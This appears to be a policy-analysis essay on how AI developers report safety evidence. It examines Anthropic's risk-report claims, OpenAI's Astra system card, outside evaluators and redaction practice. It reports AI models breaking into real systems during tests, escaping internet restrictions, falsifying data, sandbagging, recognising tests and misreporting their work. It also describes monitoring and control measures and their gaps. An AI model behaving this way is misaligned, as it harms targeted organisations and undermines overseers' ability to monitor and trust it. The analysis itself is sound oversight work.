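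Under STREAM's criteria, the developer should state how long the relevant staff had to interpret the results before deployment and report any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

The timing of a review matters because the last results to arrive often come from the version the company is about to release, which makes them the most relevant. On 1 September OpenAI announced that it considered Astra's safeguards sufficient, and said in the same post that a new wave of red-teaming was still under way. It released the model two days later. The reviewers may already have had enough evidence, but OpenAI did not say in the post when they received the results or what they would have done if the last round had gone badly.

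Companies may worry that reviewers will soften their objections if they expect to see them in print. A company can avoid this by publishing the number of dissenters and their reasons without their names. Otherwise, the public learns of doubts only when someone leaves. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* identifies David Robinson as the lead writer of the Astra system card. Robinson has since resigned from OpenAI and written that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". That doesn't show that he or any reviewer opposed Astra's release. The card would have told readers more if it had stated whether reviewers disagreed.

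Anthropic has set a good precedent. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names its two internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. The company published the internal review together with one by METR, so readers could compare the report's argument with the views of two well-informed colleagues.

### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a company can explain the reasoning behind its risk judgements. It covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the misalignment argument is the most formal of the three.

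Anthropic counts a model's internal processing as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model. The processing must also be able to affect what the model does. Honest mistakes, such as an agent wrecking a database through sloppy work, don't count.

The company then divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. Some might be unknown but "pervasive", which means that it would appear across a wide range of situations, so tests ought to reveal it. The rest might be unknown and "context-dependent", appearing only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is:

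chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm the safeguards fail to stop

Anthropic adds the three products together. Five of its eight claims supply estimates for the formula.

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful it is | Whether safeguards would stop a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
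| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence than in Claim 3 (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Two of the other three claims are assumptions behind these estimates. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to pursue a harmful plan without anyone noticing. Claim 7 is that the company has considered the right threats. Claim 8 covers a separate danger and is that there is little risk from misalignment that someone creates on purpose, for example by poisoning the training data.

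### The claim that the others depend on

Claim 1 matters most. Anthropic supports it with tests in which its models are bad at reasoning in ways people can't follow, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to act. If the models became good at these things, both the alignment tests and the monitoring would be less reliable.

Suppose a company puts the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment at 1% and thinks its safeguards would fail to stop half of the harm. Multiplying the two gives 0.5%. Now suppose the model can hide its behaviour, so the tests understated the chance of misalignment and the monitors miss more than the company thought. If the true figures are 10% and 90%, the product is 9%, eighteen times the company's estimate. The error is this large because the false assumption that the model could not hide its behaviour affected two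 of the numbers in the formula.

Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. OpenAI would find it harder to make Claim 1 about Astra, because its testers found that the model could underperform undetected when they told it to.

Anthropic also lists four main limitations of its argument:

- The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
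- Their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger.
- They may recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

The third of these weakens the evidence for several claims. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned that a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also accepts that its measures of this awareness are imperfect. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but notes that it is circular to use tests to show that a model can't deceive its testers.

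He finds Claim 4 less well supported because it rests mostly on Anthropic's experience. According to the contents list, Claim 3 takes up about twelve pages and Claim 4 about two, although Anthropic is less confident in Claim 4.

Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7 outright. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research or copying itself to outside computers, and explains why each is unlikely to succeed. He objects that a company's defences against dangers it has foreseen are poor evidence of how it would handle one it hasn't. The definition of misalignment adds to the problem, because he thinks much of the damage in OpenAI's recent incidents was an unintended side effect. Anthropic can reasonably limit the scope of one argument, but readers should not take "low" as its estimate of all the harm its models might do on their own.

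### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic concluded that its claims supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain. The cybersecurity incidents were a large part of the reason. In three cases that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests because an outside evaluation environment was unintentionally connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

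The incidents are most relevant to Claim 5, which says that safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe, because Anthropic did not notice the incidents when they happened. It found them later by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the model might have had internet access. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should be sure that the company would notice something worse.

The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company had found the relevant transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out, and found nothing else as serious.

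The January incident happened before the February risk report, in which Anthropic rated the risk "very low". None of the four incidents was close to a catastrophe, and in each one Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation. But the company had based its earlier confidence partly on a record with a serious gap. Choosing a higher rating than the argument supports is a sensible way to allow for such gaps, and Mowshowitz would have done the same even if he had accepted nearly all the claims.

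He also found an inconsistency. Claim 8 puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low", so the total could not have been "very low" whatever the other claims showed. The precaution may therefore have made no difference.

It is hard to tell how large a change the new rating is. In April, after assessing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, the summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card first called the risk "low". Anthropic changed this to "very low" on June 25 to match the body of the card. Someone who read only the summaries would have seen the rating rise and fall in June, then rise in August, but only the August rise was a change in Anthropic's assessment.

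A developer could make such changes clearer by defining each rating as a range of probabilities. If "very low" meant a chance of catastrophe below one in 10,000 a year and "low" meant up to one in 1,000, readers would know how much worse the August rating could be. The developer would also have to decide whether it believed the risk fell within the range it reported.

### What outsiders can check

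Readers can check whether the conclusion follows from the claims, which is how Mowshowitz noticed the problem with Claim 8. They can also compare the claims with Anthropic's admissions. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discloses later in the report that it once left agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored and unrestricted. This lapse is relevant to Claim 5 because monitoring can't catch agents it doesn't cover.

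Outsiders are much less able to assess claims about training. Part of Claim 3 depends on Anthropic's experience of deliberately training models to misbehave, and another part depends on the methods it used to train its current models. Mowshowitz found these parts especially hard to judge. METR's review of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also relied only on the report, though on Anthropic's internal version.

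The report is hard to compare with the previous one because Anthropic reorganised the argument. In Anthropic's February report, the chapter was about "sabotage", and its first two claims concerned prior expectations and the alignment assessment. A table matching the old claims to the new ones would show which parts Anthropic strengthened, weakened or dropped.

The August report also includes a review of about two pages by Claude. Claude warned that Anthropic may be training its models towards the measures it uses to judge them, which would make good results less informative. This criticism is useful, and readers can look up the passages it cites. Approval from Claude would be much less useful, because a model that was hiding something would also have reason to approve.

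### Why review before internal use needs reporting

Under Claim 5, Anthropic judges that catastrophic harm from outside use of its models is unlikely compared with harm from internal use. This is plausible because a customer's agent might have access to one company's files, while an agent inside an AI developer may be able to change the code that trains the next model. If a developer reviews only the models it releases, it reviews them after the most dangerous period has begun, and it never reviews an unreleased model like Anthropic's Model 2.

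Even a review before staff start using a model can come too late. The Claude incidents happened during tests, as did the July attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A report should state what a model could reach during training and testing, when it first got access to the internet or to company systems, and what checks it had passed by then.

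In the August report, Anthropic describes its review before internal deployment in about a page, and its internal monitoring in a longer appendix. The report distinguishes monitoring that examines a model's work afterwards from measures that can block an action, such as isolated test environments, checks on new code, and protection of the model's weights. Reading a transcript the next day may be soon enough to remove a planted flaw from some code, but not to retrieve stolen weights, so Anthropic argues separately about reversible and irreversible harms.

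Anthropic's rules leave it considerable freedom. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that senior executives, the board and the trust that oversees the company can veto some large advances in capability, but that models do not have to pass a fixed test before release. Once Anthropic realises that an internal model requires an updated risk assessment, it has 30 days to make the update, which is a long time when staff may already use the model every day.

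In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a related complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Calvin says the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its scaling policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, a detailed public account of each internal review matters more, because outsiders have few firm rules to hold the company to.

### How OpenAI restricted its own use of Astra

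OpenAI gives a short but fairly specific account of internal use in the Astra system card. Its Preparedness Framework required safeguards even inside the company because of the model's cyber abilities and its ability to act by itself. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, limited access to them, and monitored all work in which Astra used tools. The monitoring system alerts staff, who can stop a task. New versions also had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before most staff could use them as coding agents.

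OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet these requirements until it complied. Separately, after the Hugging Face attack, it had paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

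These pauses show that the company was willing to delay its work for safety, at least for a few weeks. But OpenAI's account omits how many projects it stopped, what score a new version needed on the alignment tests, how long the restricted period lasted, and whether any version failed. The description could equally fit a pause of three minor experiments or of half the company's research.

A later incident shows why such an account should include response times. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Quick detection gives limited protection if staff take hours to act. Companies should report how long it takes to detect a problem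 and how long it then takes to respond, preferably using surprise drills as well as real incidents.

### What the tests of Astra's safeguards support

OpenAI's main claims about Astra's safeguards and behaviour differ in how well its tests support them.

| OpenAI's claim | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Astra resists attempts to get harmful cyber help | It refused 91.5% of requests in a jailbreak test, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | How often a persistent attacker would succeed against all the safeguards together |
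| It does not attack systems outside its task | No attempts in a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, against 56% for Sol | Whether this holds in situations unlike that attack |
| It accepts a refusal from an automatic reviewer | It never tried to get around one in testing | Whether this holds late in a long task |
| It misbehaves less in ordinary work | About half as many serious flags as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | How much the monitor missed |
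| The safeguards on OpenAI's products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack | "Retrospective testing" | OpenAI's post gives no results |

The 91.5% figure is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each of ten attempts independently had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

This shows why a single refusal rate is not enough, but it is not an estimate of the danger to the public, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other safeguards, including classifiers and checks on suspicious accounts. The system card also reports a better measure, in which the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

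The drop in flags could partly reflect misbehaviour that is harder to see, rather than less misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. Having people check a random sample of unflagged tasks would help to separate the two explanations.

A model that never misbehaves in 100 independent test runs could still have a true misbehaviour rate of about 3%. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found, after the release, that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. The tests differed, so this finding doesn't refute OpenAI's results, but it greatly weakens the broad claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope.

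OpenAI released Astra with several conditions. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and other defenders were to get access later. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a model that refuses more, and the misalignment monitor can pause or stop a task. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI did not say what evidence would lead it to relax these conditions or withdraw the model. Publishing those criteria would let outsiders check whether OpenAI later followed them.

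### When a review stops a release

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, The Irish Times, 2026). OpenAI also mentions the decision in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

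The more specific findings come from the press. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. The model also sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe, according to the Journal. The Irish Times attributes the finding on deception to the Journal, while Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* attributes it to Jain. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI has said on the record that the model was more deceptive. Asianet Newsable also relays the Journal's report that OpenAI will keep the underlying model for further training.

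This decision is easy to confuse with the pause in training that OpenAI announced three days earlier. That pause followed the incident of 20 September, which OpenAI says involved a different model. An official notice covering both the decision and the pause could have prevented the confusion.

Companies have some reason to say little about a model they don't release. A detailed account may embarrass them, and other companies may then conclude it is safer to keep quiet. California's law doesn't require a transparency report for a model that never reaches a third party. But the usual security argument for secrecy is weaker for such a model, because attackers can't use a model that the company has kept to itself.

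There is also a strong reason to publish reports on models that failed the review. If the public sees reports only on models that passed, it can't tell whether the review is strict or approves everything. A blocked release is some of the best evidence that the review has real power, and the results would show how bad a model has to be before the company holds it back.

OpenAI could have published a two-page notice listing the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, its scores and GPT-6 Astra's, the required scores, and who made the decision. The notice would also have been useful seven weeks later, in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers need the earlier scores to tell whether the newer model passes the tests that its predecessor failed.

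The notice should also cover what happens to the model inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe internally too, but that it has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. This suggests a model can be too unsafe to release and still be acceptable for some internal work. That may be reasonable if staff use it in isolation to study its faults. Giving the model access to the company's code would be much harder to justify, since an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did could do more damage there than in most customers' accounts.

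## Reporting outside tests and withheld information

Developers often invite outside organisations to test a model before release. Readers tend to trust these results more than the company's own, although an outside test can be just as weak. If a security firm gets two days with a version of the model that refuses most of its requests, the firm will probably find little, and the developer can then truthfully report that independent experts found no serious problems.

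### What to report about an outside evaluator

Suppose the company in the water-supply example hires a security firm to check its results. Readers need to know the firm's name and relevant experience, who paid it, which version of the model it tested, what the company told it, how long it had, and whether it could publish freely. The company could report in a few lines that it paid the firm $90,000 regardless of the findings, gave it 20 working days with the helpful-only model and the results of the company's own trial, and had no right to block publication. The report should then quote the firm's conclusion and list anything the firm wanted to test but couldn't.

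*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for this kind of information, which a developer can add to an existing system card. The format has six headings: who the evaluators were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. "Integrity" covers how the developer chose and paid the evaluators.

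Staufer and colleagues checked 20 reports published between 2023 and 2025 and found that few included this information. They scored each heading from 0 to 2. The average was 1.15 for how the evaluators worked, 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Seven of the reports came from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI), and all seven scored 0 for integrity. The scores measure only what the evaluators reported, so a 0 doesn't mean they had a conflict of interest, but readers had no way to rule one out.

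### Three levels of access

"External testing" can range from a few days of typing questions to a month with access to the model's internal workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of access: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them, and how long they have. It combines these into three levels, each including everything in the level below.

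| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions, read the answers and the written reasoning, use a helpful-only version, switch filters off | System prompt, dangerous topics in the training data, basic statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
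| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model on the evaluator's own data, see how probable each next word was, see how the filters responded | Detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | A large jump in ability |
| AL3, "white-box" | See and change the model's internal calculations, examine the filters directly | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A release that depends on the result |

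The level of access affects how much an evaluator can conclude from not finding a dangerous behavior. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with AL1 access who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With AL2 access, the evaluator can use the word probabilities to estimate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

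The 20-day figure comes from the EU Code of Practice, which considers 20 days appropriate for most evaluations. Companies have often allowed much less. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They think companies could offer AL2 now, using ordinary legal and technical protections. However, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

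A developer should report each of the three aspects as well as the overall level, because the aspects are often at different levels and a single label hides this. OpenAI gave Apollo Research a near-final version of Astra for three days and let it see the model's written reasoning for two of them. The access to the model was reasonable, but three days is far too short even for AL1. Other testers of Astra learned which stage of the safeguards had blocked each request, which is a feature of AL2, but OpenAI doesn't say how long they had.

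### The AEF-1 standard at SecureBio

Outside testers' access has limited use if the developer can rewrite their findings. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent work. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that tested Astra, helped write the standard and has published an account of how it applies it.

SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no money. It never accepts payment that depends on the results, and it discloses the funding, or the lack of it, in its public reports. It asks for a version of the model close to the one the company will release, and another without safety training or filters. If it thinks its access was too limited to assess something relevant, it says so in its report.

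The developer sees that report before publication and can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to remove, but it can't have poor results or embarrassing findings removed. SecureBio also commits to telling readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions, which few developers do in their own reports.

Two further practices protect the tests. SecureBio keeps some tasks to itself and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the tasks it shares. If a model does much better on the shared tasks, the developer may have trained on them. SecureBio also gives companies only overall scores, so they can't work on the questions their model got wrong.

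These rules can't remove every conflict of interest. An evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it is unpaid. Some of the rules also apply only when SecureBio publishes its own report, which it plans to do "when necessary and helpful". If the developer's summary is the only public account, readers may never see the statement about funding.

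### SecureBio's results on Astra

In the Astra system card, OpenAI states that SecureBio tested a pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. OpenAI switched off its classifiers for the capability tests so that SecureBio could bring out as much ability as possible. This describes the access well, but OpenAI's account of the work omits how long SecureBio had, whether anyone paid it, and whether it could publish its findings.

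Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two versions of its virology test, but did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and clearly worse on World-Class Bio (61.6% against 67.6%). It improved on longer practical tasks. When SecureBio asked the helpful-only version to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, it reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol.

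#### Why 57.8% and 63.11% can both be right

OpenAI reports a virology score of 63.11% for Astra, while SecureBio's figure is 57.8%. Most of the difference comes from refused questions, which OpenAI counts as successes and SecureBio leaves out.

OpenAI also gives the unadjusted score, 55.78%, so readers can convert its result to SecureBio's method. The adjustment added 7.33 percentage points, which means that Astra refused about 7.33% of the 322 questions, or roughly 24. Leaving those out gives:

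55.78 ÷ (100 − 7.33) ≈ 60.2%

So the counting method explains about 2.9 of the 5.3 points between the two figures. The other 2.4 points may have arisen because the two organisations tested slightly different versions, used different settings or disagreed about which answers were refusals, and some of the gap could be chance. OpenAI doesn't discuss the gap. It doesn't affect the rating here, because both scores are far above the indicative threshold of 31%, but it could change the rating on a test where the scores were closer to the threshold.

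Developers should also report the number of refusals alongside SecureBio's scores, because its method excludes refused questions. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio notes that two older models outscored GPT-5.5 on some tests under this method, but that those models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. If a model refuses 90 questions out of 100, its score depends on the remaining ten, which are probably the ones that looked least dangerous. For Astra, OpenAI gives SecureBio's scores without the number of refusals. It also omits a virology score for the helpful-only version, and that score would have largely avoided the problem.

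#### A larger disagreement about safeguards

The results of the two sets of refusal tests differ much more than the virology scores do. In its own biology tests, OpenAI found that Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests and 97% of "dual-use" ones, which could serve either research or harm. In SecureBio's test, Astra with safeguards refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. That is better than Sol's 66.2%, but Astra still gave a substantive answer to about one in six.

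The most likely explanation for the gap is that SecureBio wants models to refuse some requests that OpenAI allows. If so, the gap reflects a disagreement about policy, and readers can learn little from it about how easily someone could get around the safeguards. But the answers to those requests could still be dangerous. When SecureBio tested Sol, it noted that the answers a model gives instead of refusing can vary a lot in risk. OpenAI includes that remark but doesn't say how risky Astra's answers were. A developer whose own result is 97% or more should explain why an outside specialist got 83%.

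OpenAI also doesn't make clear what part SecureBio's findings played in the rating. It concludes that Astra isn't Critical in biology because the model is below the threshold on OpenAI's own four tests. In SecureBio's testing, an answer to a task about evading biosecurity screening got full marks for the first time, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the plan would work efficiently or reliably. That doubt may be a good reason to give the result little weight, but OpenAI should have said whether it was its reason.

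### Warnings from AISI and Apollo

Evaluators usually know better than anyone what their tests can't show, but a summary can easily omit their warnings about these limits. OpenAI includes most of these warnings in the Astra card, but they appear well after the opening summary.

AISI built a new test for Astra based on real cases in which models had attacked open-source software projects. Astra had to solve a difficult hacking exercise in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, it attacked software outside the exercise. It sometimes invented identities or made useful contributions to a project first, to win its developers' trust. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside software in 2 of 500 runs.

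AISI cautions that Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test. But AISI also notes that other companies' models had wrongly claimed that parts of their environment were simulated and then taken real actions. AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card.

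OpenAI reports all of this in the alignment chapter. In the seven-point summary at the top, it writes that Astra is stronger than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope" but does not mention that AISI, a government institute, saw Astra leave its scope in one run out of eight. The summary does refer readers to the alignment chapter for the limits of the tests.

The chapter on monitoring has a better summary. AISI estimated that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. OpenAI says the figure "may have increased by about an order of magnitude", which is close to the actual ratio of 8.6 and keeps the uncertainty. The chapter also includes AISI's warnings that contamination may have inflated the estimate and that AISI had limited time. AISI "makes no claims about the overall monitorability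 of the model" because it hadn't tested whether Astra could evade monitors. OpenAI did test this, so it could draw a broader conclusion, but it couldn't claim AISI's support for that conclusion.

Apollo gave the clearest warning. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, good or bad, because it had so little time and because Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning effort it used. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for Sol. If OpenAI had published these figures without Apollo's conclusion, readers would have taken them as strong reassurance.

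### What the evaluators publish themselves

Readers can check a developer's summary against the evaluator's own report. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, agrees with the system card on the main point, that Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But it also gives an overall judgement that OpenAI leaves out of its summary of the work, that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems".

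Irregular adds comparisons that help interpret some of the scores in the card. OpenAI gives Astra's average success on short tasks there as 100% for simulated network attacks, 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, and 52% for evasion, but leaves out Sol's results. Irregular reports that Sol had scored 94%, 85% and 51%. Astra had therefore barely improved at avoiding detection, a reassuring result that readers could not have learned from the card.

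In a post on 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI announced that Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The card has no comparison with Sol on this test. OpenAI updated the card the day after AISI's post to add an appendix on its dots agents, but the change log doesn't mention the finding, which OpenAI could have disclosed with one sentence and a link.

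SecureBio has published its own reports on earlier models. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that SecureBio had access to several versions and presents results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". This careful wording reflects that SecureBio knew what OpenAI had told it but could not confirm that the public would get the same model.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teamers had confirmed the fix. That may be true, but AISI could not confirm it. When a developer changes a model or its safeguards after an outside test, it should say so beside the result and state whether the evaluator has tested the new version.

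OpenAI reports that "four private red-teaming organizations" tried to get past Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. It describes their access and the criteria in some detail but doesn't name the organizations, so readers can't check their records or ask them whether they agree with the summary. If the organizations have a good reason to stay anonymous, OpenAI could give it.

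### Deciding what to publish

Some test results are too dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological safety tests sets out three tiers of disclosure, based on discussions among the forum's member AI companies and outside experts. The table applies these tiers to the hypothetical virus test.

| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs there | In the virus test |
|---|---|---|---|
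| 1 | The public | The research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, the main findings and the study's limits | The score, the experts' score and one sample question with the virus blacked out |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, interpretation of results and an outline of how testers enhanced the model | Which steps in growing the virus defeat most beginners |
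| 3 | Only those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer or a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets | A prompt that makes the released model give the full procedure |

The tiers are a sensible starting point, and the Frontier Model Forum allows material to move between them. Developers can share details of a model's weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Without a rule like this, companies may keep information secret long after the danger has passed.

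The Frontier Model Forum puts elicitation methods in the second tier. This conflicts with STREAM, the reporting checklist, which gives full marks only to developers that describe those methods publicly in detail. The forum acknowledges that many experts want these details public, and suggests that developers could at least publish the hours they spent or the general approach. That is a workable compromise because it would show readers whether the testers worked for an afternoon or for three months, while revealing almost nothing to an attacker.

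The forum also lets the tier depend on the result, so a company that finds its model has crossed a threshold may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This protects against misuse, but the public may learn least about the most dangerous models. It also gives a company an excuse to withhold poor evidence. Deciding the tier for each item before testing, and announcing any later change, would make that excuse harder to use.

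### Attestations

A developer can withhold material from the public and still let someone check it. Under STREAM, an omission is acceptable if an independent body attests to the missing material. For example, the developer could give the full report to a government testing institute, which then publicly confirms that it has read the missing part and states what it concluded.

A useful attestation covers whether the public summary is accurate, whether the withheld evidence supports the verdict, and what the reviewers couldn't check. A statement such as "We have reviewed the full report" confirms only that the report exists. The developer should also disclose who chose the reviewers and who paid them, as it would for an outside test.

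The body must also be independent of the developer. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. The assurance reduced the chance that METR's tests had missed something OpenAI already knew. But it was OpenAI's statement about its own evidence, so it can't replace a check by an outsider who has read the internal results.

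### A test for a good redaction

When a developer removes information from a public report, readers should still be able to tell what kind of information it was, why it was removed, who outside the company has seen it, and whether it affects the conclusion. Three examples from OpenAI's Astra card cover the first two points well and the last two less well.

| What OpenAI withheld | Reason | Who has seen it | Effect on the conclusion |
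|---|---|---|---|
| The names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, and how it did so | Some systems may still have the flaws | OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers | Not stated |
| Three detailed scenarios for biological attacks | They could help an attacker | "Select trusted third parties", unnamed | Not stated |
| Parts of its internal report on safeguards | They could help an attacker | OpenAI's reviewers and leadership; no outsider mentioned | Not stated |

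The first redaction is easy to justify, since naming the software could put its users at risk, but it limits what readers can check. The Critical rating depends on whether Astra can break into "hardened" systems, and readers can't judge how hardened an unnamed browser is. The maintainers could have confirmed that the second attempt targeted a version with all its normal protections. OpenAI could also have promised to publish the names once the maintainers had fixed the flaws.

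The third is more of a problem because the hidden report informed the decision to release the model. Attackers could use a list of the safeguards' weak points, but OpenAI could have let AISI or another institute read the report and publish a few lines on whether it supports the claim that the safeguards are sufficient.

Anthropic has been more open with its reviewers. Readers of its February risk report know that METR has seen the passages on automated research that Anthropic cut from the public version. But METR still had many questions after reading them, which suggests that some of the information it needed was never in the report.

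A good notice can be short. For the virus test, with invented details, it might read:

> We have removed the name of the virus and the answers to 12 questions, because together they would help someone grow it. The national testing institute has read the full version and publishes its own statement alongside this report. It agrees that the model is below our threshold, but it thinks our beginners had too little time. The removed answers include the two on which the model did best, so the public examples make the model look slightly weaker than it is. We will review these redactions in March.

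A company would be most tempted to leave out the sentence about the two best answers. Even if each redaction can be justified on its own, the report can still mislead readers if the removed parts contain most of the bad news.

### Secrecy and weak evidence

The case for secrecy combines several concerns that deserve different treatment, including misuse and security. To prevent misuse, a developer can remove the answers to a weapons-related test and lose little credibility, because readers don't need them to judge the method. A similar argument applies to security, since a filter's exact settings are much more useful to an attacker than to most readers.

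Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold safety evidence, because a leak mostly harms the company, while secrecy that hides a bad test may harm everyone else. The concern is still legitimate. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with AL2 access could work out details of a model's size and design, and that one who works for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge between them. They also list protections that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. These agreements should cover specific technical details and never the evaluator's findings, or the company could use them to suppress criticism.

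These protections take staff time, which is scarce before a release. That is a fair reason for a small developer to share less, but a weak one for a company with billions of dollars in revenue and a model it considers Critical.

If readers accept secrecy too easily, they can't distinguish good evidence from bad. Suppose two companies each announce that confidential tests put their model below the threshold. One ran a four-month laboratory trial with 200 people, while the other asked the model 30 questions in an afternoon. The public can't see the difference, so the second company gets the same credit for almost no work, and the first has less reason to run such an expensive trial again. An outside reviewer's attestation would let readers tell the two apart. A company that won't let any outsider look may have a good reason, but readers shouldn't give its result much weight.

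How much a developer publishes should also depend on what the evaluation found. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts argue that developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is correct, the test details are of little use to an attacker, and outsiders need them to check whether the testers missed something. A developer that concludes the model does have the ability has a stronger reason to withhold the model's outputs. Readers then mostly need to know whether the safeguards work, and an outside body can check that privately and publish its conclusions.
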